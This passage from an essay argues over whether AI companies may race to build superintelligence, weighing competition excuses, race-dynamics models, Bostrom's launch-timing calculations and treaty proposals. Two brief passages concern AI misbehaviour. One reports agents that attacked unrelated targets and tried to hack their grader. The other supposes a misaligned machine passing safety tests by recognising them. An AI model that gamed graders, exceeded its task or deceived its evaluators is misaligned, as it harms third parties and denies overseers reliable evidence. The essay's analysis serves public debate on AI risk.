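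AI researchers disagreed widely in 2023 about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, but few people would call a technology safe if more than a third of its researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

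The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults along with the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the institute campaigns for restrictions and a question's wording easily sways people who have thought little about the subject. The poll is also a year old and covers only one country. But the wording would have to be enormously biased to hide strong public support for building superintelligence now, and it is up to the builders to show that such support exists, because they are the ones who need it.

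## Whether the duty holds when rivals would build it anyway

Builders who don't have the public's agreement often argue that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will build superintelligence first, so the careful company lowers the total risk by going ahead. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Coxon described a similar belief among his colleagues at Anthropic.

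One excuse for building superintelligence when rivals would build it anyway is that everyone is safer if the company goes ahead. People often confuse this with the weaker excuse that stopping would not change the chance of extinction.

### Making no difference and making things better

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but if that excused them both, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it changes nothing by itself. Similarly, the companies trying to build superintelligence together create a risk that would not exist if they all stopped, even if each is replaceable.

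Parfit's answer does not work against someone whose participation makes the outcome better. In an example published in 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams objected that this ignores an important idea, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than for what other people do.

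George's case is easier to defend than the builders' because he helps by working slowly. A careful company has to finish before its rivals, so it must be very good at the work it considers dangerous.

Some critics compare the builders to a man who learns that several gangs plan to murder his neighbour and decides to attempt it himself, using a method that is less likely to succeed. Defenders compare them to a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a dying patient. The surgeon comparison fits the builders' intentions better, since they don't want anyone to die. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission unless the patient is unconscious and can't wait. Humanity can be asked, and in the October 2025 poll most American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI yet.

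Still, the excuse would be hard to dismiss if its factual claims were true. Lowering the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% would save 400 million lives on average, and someone who refused to do it to avoid being complicit would need a very good reason.

### What the excuse assumes

Suppose the risk of extinction is *a* if the careful company builds superintelligence first and *b* if its rival does. If the company goes ahead, it has a chance *w* of finishing first. If it stops, the rival has a chance *q* of building superintelligence anyway. The risk is then *qb* if the company stops and *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* if it goes ahead. The rival is an excuse for going ahead only if the second figure is lower.

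The table starts with a case in which the excuse works and changes one assumption at a time. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Situation | Risk if the company stops | Risk if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's risk is 10%, the rival's is 20%, each is equally likely to finish first, and the rival will never stop | 20% | 15% |
| The company is really no more careful than its rival | 20% | 20% |
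| There is a 40% chance that the rival stops if the company does | 12% | 15% |
| The company's entry speeds up the race and adds six percentage points to both risks | 20% | 21% |

For the excuse to hold, the rival also has to be close. If it is three years behind, the company can spend nearly three years on safety and still finish first, so the excuse justifies no more haste than the company needs to stay ahead.

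Several rivals seem to be close. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. These estimates concern today's models, and nobody knows how far those are from superintelligence. Following is also easier than leading, so if Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American methods, they might slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

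It is harder to show that a company is more careful than its rivals. If three companies each believe that the other two are less careful, at most one of them is right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and he thinks every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it. This advice is sensible, but it weakens any claim that only Anthropic is safe.

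The case for a careful company building superintelligence also depends on how much its care reduces the risk. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the careful company's might have a 48% chance of causing human extinction, and its rival's a 50% chance. If each were equally likely to finish first, the careful company would lower the total risk from 50% to 49% by joining the race, and it might well cause the extinction itself.

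There is little direct evidence on whether rivals would also stop, because no leading company has tried stopping. But the excuse holds only if rivals are very determined to continue. In the first row of the table, a 25% chance that the rival would also stop is enough to make stopping as safe as going ahead.

The last assumption is that the company doesn't speed up the race by joining it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they warn that an American attempt to build it first could provoke such a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and a Chinese government could reasonably take that as a reason to start its own. Rendall and colleagues add that a race might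 end in war even if nobody loses control of an AI, because each side would worry that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Legg's objection to caution

Shane Legg put the case against caution to Yudkowsky in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand was unlikely to build AGI first. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods, so Legg thought its work probably wouldn't affect the future of humanity.

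Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome will be good. Beating a dangerous rival helps only if your own machine would be better. Legg answered that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

Nesov partly agreed. He thought that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success should go ahead if disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. This permission is narrow, because it applies only when builders know that their plan has some chance of working and the alternative is almost certain death. If the rival's machine had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a plan with a 1% chance of success would be far worse than letting the rival go ahead.

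Yudkowsky thought that researchers would not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had. He suspected that they feared somebody else finishing first much more than they feared killing six billion people by mistake. He acknowledged that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, but the suspicion is plausible, since researchers have seen competitors beat them before and have never seen anyone cause human extinction.

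A commenter called Yvain asked when a team racing to build superintelligence would get a better expected result from going full speed ahead than from doing more safety research. He thought the team should continue the research until the last moment at which it was confident it would still win.

Carl Shulman accepted that a team could in principle be right to drop a precaution to beat a more reckless rival, but said that this reasoning goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Suppose your team and a rival are equally likely to finish first. Your machine would carry a 10% risk and your rival's a 30% risk, so the total risk is 20%. If you skip a round of tests, your own risk rises to 14% and your chance of winning to 60%. The total is then 20.4%, so you should do the tests. But if you wrongly believe your rival's risk is 50%, skipping the tests seems to reduce the total from 30% to 28.4%,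 and so seems to be your duty.

### A model of the race

Your rival can reason in the same way about you. Five years after that discussion, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when every team trades safety for speed. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by neglecting safety.
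- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first machine. The machine is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

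Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Since a win is worth 0.8, it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The team comes out ahead by lowering safety, so the other team does the same. They continue until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, which leaves the world with a 50% chance of disaster.

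In general, when nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
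|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk unless the risk is already zero. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. For example, with µ = 10 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

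Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about whoever is just behind. With enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead has to keep its safety level down to 0.3, because at any higher level the team in second place could overtake it by taking a big enough gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it finds it is weak. Teams without any information have neither reason to gamble on safety. In 2026, companies constantly publish test scores, from which their rivals can see how close the race is.

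The model can't be used to estimate the real probability of disaster. It assumes that somebody always builds the machine, so it leaves out the choice not to build, which the duty of precaution would most often require. An enmity of 1 is also hard to believe when the disaster is extinction, because a company whose rival succeeds loses a market, but its employees and their families survive. Builders who understood this would have much less reason to risk disaster in order to win.

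But the model shows why the excuse is dangerous when everyone uses it. In the two-team example, each team has a 50% chance of winning and its machine has a 50% chance of being safe, so it has a 25% chance of winning with a safe machine. If both teams chose complete safety, that chance would rise to 50% for each, and there would be no disaster. But they could not rely on each other's good intentions, because if one team kept to complete safety, the other could raise its own chance from 50% to about 54% by secretly lowering its safety level to 0.9. An agreement between them would therefore need inspections.

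### What the builders said in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made the excuse that rivals would build it anyway part of its policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its new safety framework, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a company will seldom have such a lead. Two evenly matched companies that both followed this rule would never pause, even if both wanted to. If each instead promised to pause as soon as the other did, either could start a joint pause by pausing first.

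Some employees of the leading companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his September 2026 essay. Their support matters because a company can't outpace its rivals if its researchers refuse to do the work.

In the essay, Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he writes, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He proposes three steps:

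1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development. But it could make the other two easier, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if outsiders can catch them breaking it. Amodei does not want to halt training and hopes to gain the extra time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. But if another year would greatly reduce the risk, building at the present pace must be much riskier than waiting. His reason for not simply taking the year is that others would continue.

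Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, records that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported this as a call from both men to slow down. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. It is difficult to insist that rivals would never slow down when their leaders publicly say they want to, although supporting a joint slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody proposes terms.

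In November Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and barred each new model that advances the frontier from research on future models, except for safety work, for 14 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but six weeks is only about an eighth of the shorter period he had said would help. Even so, the delay is evidence that a company can take some precautions despite competition.

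In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and that this matters enormously when many others are able to build it too. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but how the others build AI may depend on whether Anthropic is competing with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads other companies to race as well.

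Other critics think it would matter a great deal if even one company stopped. Hardly any company has ever closed a business worth billions because its product might kill everyone. Politicians can dismiss a company's warnings as marketing while it keeps selling, but they would find a shutdown much harder to ignore. Employees of the remaining companies might also begin to ask why they were still there. Defenders of Anthropic reply that the other companies would carry on and Anthropic would lose its influence over laws and safety practices. Its researchers and investors might move to a competitor.

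Neither side can prove whether rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Google kept releasing new models that autumn, but the last of the four that Freedom Bunker lists came out on 18 November, before Amodei announced his delay. Those releases therefore can't show how Google would respond if Anthropic stopped. Since builders bear the burden of proof, this uncertainty counts against using rivals as an excuse.

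### A duty to seek agreement

If a company's excuse for building superintelligence is that its rivals won't stop, it has a duty to do what it can to make stopping possible for them, even if the excuse succeeds. At the very least, it should say publicly on what terms it would stop, let outsiders inspect it, and support laws that would bind both it and its competitors. If it lobbies against an agreement with its rivals, it can't use them as an excuse.

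An agreement between rival companies might be illegal under competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to help arrange talks between them and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability could not advance without evidence that it was safe.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that regulating the leading companies would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, and perhaps to keep the companies' lobbyists away from the people drafting it, but weak reasons to have no agreement, since the same companies have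 even more power over everyone else under the present arrangement.

Governments may be a bigger obstacle. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Each government can then use the other's refusal to excuse its own, as developers do with their rivals.

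Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty of November 2025 to deal with this problem. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people knew how to build it safely. They would be the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence that the other was complying, so neither would have to trust the other.

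The limits on training would depend on controlling AI chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of these specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the monitored chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

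Better methods can make a model more capable without more chips, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes inspections harder. This ban is probably the treaty's weakest part, because a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a large computing centre. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

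They think an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough, because without enforcement elsewhere it might hold for only a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They also admit that the treaty would make the United States give up its lead, delay useful applications of AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking secrets during inspections. They think avoiding extinction justifies these drawbacks, though people who think the risk is much lower will disagree.

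Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. But the longer governments delay, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Builders who keep racing until their rivals agree to stop therefore make that agreement less likely to work.

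## Whether the benefits of superintelligence can justify the risk

Even if competition from rivals doesn't excuse builders, they may still argue that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. If it would cure diseases, end ageing and protect humanity from other disasters, then not building it would also lead to deaths. Some writers conclude that it is permissible for builders to accept a serious risk of extinction, and a few think humanity has no real choice but to take that risk.

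### Other dangers to survival

Good had claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early, and Hans Moravec gave a reason in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, since even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages over us. But in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he held that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger and more capable culture copes better with such events, and the worst ones are rare, so he thought a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

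A culture that started with a 1% risk of destruction per century and halved that risk every century would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. The same reasoning applies to safety research that halves a risk every year.

But most of Moravec's dangers give no reason to hurry. The risk from asteroids is one in a billion per year, or only one in ten million over a century's delay, and the sun will not expand for billions of years. A virus could come much sooner, but people can improve vaccines without building a superintelligence. According to Elon University's record of his predictions, Moravec said in 1995 that if people tried to reverse technological progress, "Most of us would starve". That may be true of giving up tractors, but people can keep using them without building superintelligence.

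Moravec also argues for the survival of a culture, not of the people in it. He expected humanity's "own artificial progeny" to usurp it, but denied that this would be oblivion.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted the risk for people's sake. Bill Joy reported in 2000 that Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving the three technologies Joy wanted to give up. Kurzweil still rejected a general relinquishment in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), because he thought it would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce it and drive the work underground. But a better than even chance of survival allows a risk of nearly 50%, so the cures would have to be worth a great deal to justify it.

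### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much the benefits of superintelligence are worth. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will die within decades unless something changes. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it.

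His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that:

- without superintelligence, people have 40 years left to live on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30;
- if the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years;
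- if it fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once.

Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. All these limits are far above the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If Irving is right that the risk is about 50%, the launch would still pass in two of the three cases.

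The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the limit falls to 44% under Bostrom's formulas. The calculation also leaves out how the years are distributed among people. Killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving each survivor 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

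### What a delay is worth

The choice between now and never is artificial, because builders can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Waiting has a cost, since people continue to die. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

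(*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and under the rule people should stop waiting when the risk falls to 19%. The starting risk affects how long they should wait, but not this threshold. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays in the table, and the last column follows from the rule.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Launch once the risk is down to |
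|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

An early launch of superintelligence is justified if safety progress is slow, because waiting would reduce the risk only a little, and also if it is very fast, because only a short wait is needed. A launch with a 19% risk of human extinction would cause 1.5 billion deaths on average.

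The shorter delays in the table are too short even if one accepts Bostrom's approach. He assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people 40 more years on average but would mean 200 million deaths annually. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because the world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths will come later. With the real death rate of 0.8%, the rule gives a launch risk of about 6% instead of 19%, and the delay of eight months becomes eleven years. This correction is slightly too large, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

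Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before a dangerous machine exists from a pause after it exists but before its builders release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can study the actual machine. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the machine quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

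This plan assumes that the machine can be studied safely and that studying it will show what it is like. In the version with safety tests, a machine that is 80% likely to cause extinction fails four tests out of five. A misaligned machine that recognised the tests could pass all of them, and the builders would launch it sooner because of the results.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do. He warns that a badly designed pause might push the work into military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. Builders who follow the plan would still have to stop when they have a finished machine and the greatest commercial reason to release it.

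### Growth and the value of more money

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from longer life. The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) whether faster economic growth could also justify a risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner in Jones's model chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

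Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The planner should stop using the AI when the value of another year of growth is less than the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | How long to run the AI | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
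|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 40 years | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Halves each time | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| Falls to a quarter each time | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

In the second case, even endless growth would make life only about a sixth more valuable than it was at the start, so people have little reason to risk their lives for it. Jones found that the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk if the AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life can stay valuable when extra goods do not. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, and whether anything else could.

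### Objections to the gamble

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and he thinks that death doesn't matter to the dead. But every murder also brings forward a death that was going to happen anyway. If it hardly matters when people die, it also hardly matters whether superintelligence lets them live another thousand years, so Decker loses his main reason for building it.

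He also argues that anyone who thinks it wrong to endanger others would have to condemn driving, and that people who argue about how much risk is acceptable have already agreed to judge acts by their consequences. This does not follow, because a right like the one Hansson proposes can permit a one-in-a-million risk but not a one-in-ten risk.

Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but some people might not. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's surgery comparison a social planner picks the date of the operation without regard to the patient's wishes. Many people want the world to go on after them, or want to live in a world they understand, and another commenter pointed out that some find biological immortality repellent. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse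 the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share the decision.

People's interests also conflict. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's rule someone with five years left should launch at a risk of 65%, while someone with seventy years left should wait until it is 11%. The risk would take about seventeen years to fall that far, and by then the older person would probably be dead. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. It would favour a later launch if life beyond about seventy added little value, because the old would then gain little and the young could lose most of a normal life. He rejects that view of old age, arguing that people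 who were healthy and had their friends around them would have no reason to stop enjoying life at seventy.

The calculation leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that if they count equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Delay is still risky on that view, since something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed that danger against the danger of deploying AGI and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

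Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, superintelligence starts with a 20% risk, and research again removes 10% of the remaining risk per year. To give humanity the best chance of a long future, builders should wait about 29 years and launch at a risk of just under 1%. Under Bostrom's rule, they would wait eight months to launch the same machine. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should take larger risks than are good for humanity. This is worrying because builders are among those who would gain most.

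People could also avoid the gamble by extending their lives in other ways. One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety research in detail but treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom agrees that such progress would change the answer. If people became confident that ageing would kill 90% fewer of them within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer superintelligence. He replies that anti-ageing research has been slow so far, though weaker AI might speed it up.

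If superintelligence is delayed, some people will die before they can benefit from it, and those who say the benefits can come later overlook them. If a safe superintelligence could save all of the 62 million people who die each year, a year's delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. But research that cut a 10% risk to 9% in its first year would be enough, and the builders' own safety staff often estimate the risk at 10% or more.

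Bostrom's basic calculation also treats every launch that doesn't kill people as a success. A commenter on LessWrong feared that the superintelligence might obey a few powerful people, who could hold everyone else in servitude with no escape. In that case, a life expectancy of 1,400 years would make things worse by prolonging the servitude.

### Machines as successors

Some people would not consider human extinction a failure if machines lived on. Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

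AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) collects other remarks that express the same view. Asked about AI causing human extinction, Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the "accelerationist" movement, called it "counter-productive" to stay anchored to the human form if the aim is more intelligence in the universe.

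Evolution explains which creatures survive, but it doesn't make their survival good. A virus that killed everyone would also win an evolutionary contest. Moravec's talk of "robot children" is more appealing because parents expect their children to outlive them, but they don't expect to be killed by them, and a machine that replaced humanity might kill everyone. If the machine were not conscious, the result would be Good's "zombie world".

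A more serious version starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being, no matter who has it. If machines could feel far more happiness than humans from the same electricity, total well-being would be greatest when machines had nearly all the resources. Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such machines "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They do not propose getting rid of humans, and they discuss a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if the compromise covered all of it, humans would get at least ten million.

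Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers this way of thinking a threat to human survival. He argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians influence all the leading AI companies and would probably choose machines over humans if they had to. They might, for example, release a benevolent superintelligence against the wishes of voters who wanted people to stay in charge. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think machines will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think machines will be fitter to survive.

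Critch's figures are one person's impressions. Hendrycks supports his claim about influence partly by citing marriages and a shared house, which are evidence of who knows whom but not of what those people would do. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Total utilitarianism also gives builders a strong reason for caution, because a misaligned machine might kill everyone and then fill the universe with something that feels nothing.

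Still, he is right that a theory which treats human survival as a means to more well-being gives people no firm protection. His alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. That would stop people from sacrificing humanity for machines they have never met, but it might also excuse them for caring less about foreigners.

Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, which would require officials to judge employees' moral beliefs. A law against imposing a serious risk of extinction would be fairer and easier to enforce, and it would also cover people who accept the risk for money.

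### What is bad about extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but they disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards is bad too.

What Torres calls equivalence views hold that human extinction is not bad in itself. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, humanity would die out within about 120 years, and nothing bad would necessarily have happened. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity would still be a tragedy, because it would prevent future lives and leave science, art and the search for justice unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them, but almost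 all of them reject killing as a way to get there. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people choose not to have children.

Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but still thinks this would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew that humanity was ending might also suffer in a way that no smaller disaster would cause, since they couldn't take comfort in knowing that others would live on.

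These disagreements affect how much risk the benefits could justify, as the table shows.

| Moral view | Building early despite a large risk | Machines replacing humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism that counts only people now alive | Can be right if they would gain much longer lives | Bad for the people it kills, and future machines' happiness can't make up for that |
| Total utilitarianism | Usually wrong if waiting makes a long future more likely | Possibly a gain, if the machines are conscious and happier |
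| Priority to the worst off among the living | Often right, and sooner | Bad for those it kills |
| T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which forbids what people could reasonably reject | Depends on whether the young have a stronger complaint about the risk than the dying have about delay | Wrong if it harms anyone against their will |
| Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk | Wrong without very strong reasons | Wrong if people have not agreed |

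The definition of "human" can hide some of these differences. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. A superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction" in either sense. People should ask builders who promise to prevent human extinction whether they mean the survival of the eight billion humans alive today.

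## What developers and laws require today

The leading companies have published rules for catastrophic risks, which they call safety frameworks, but no company promises that the eight billion people alive today will survive. Under most of these frameworks, the company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, it needs stronger safeguards, and somebody in the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

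### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for a model's abilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it also decides when the halt ends.

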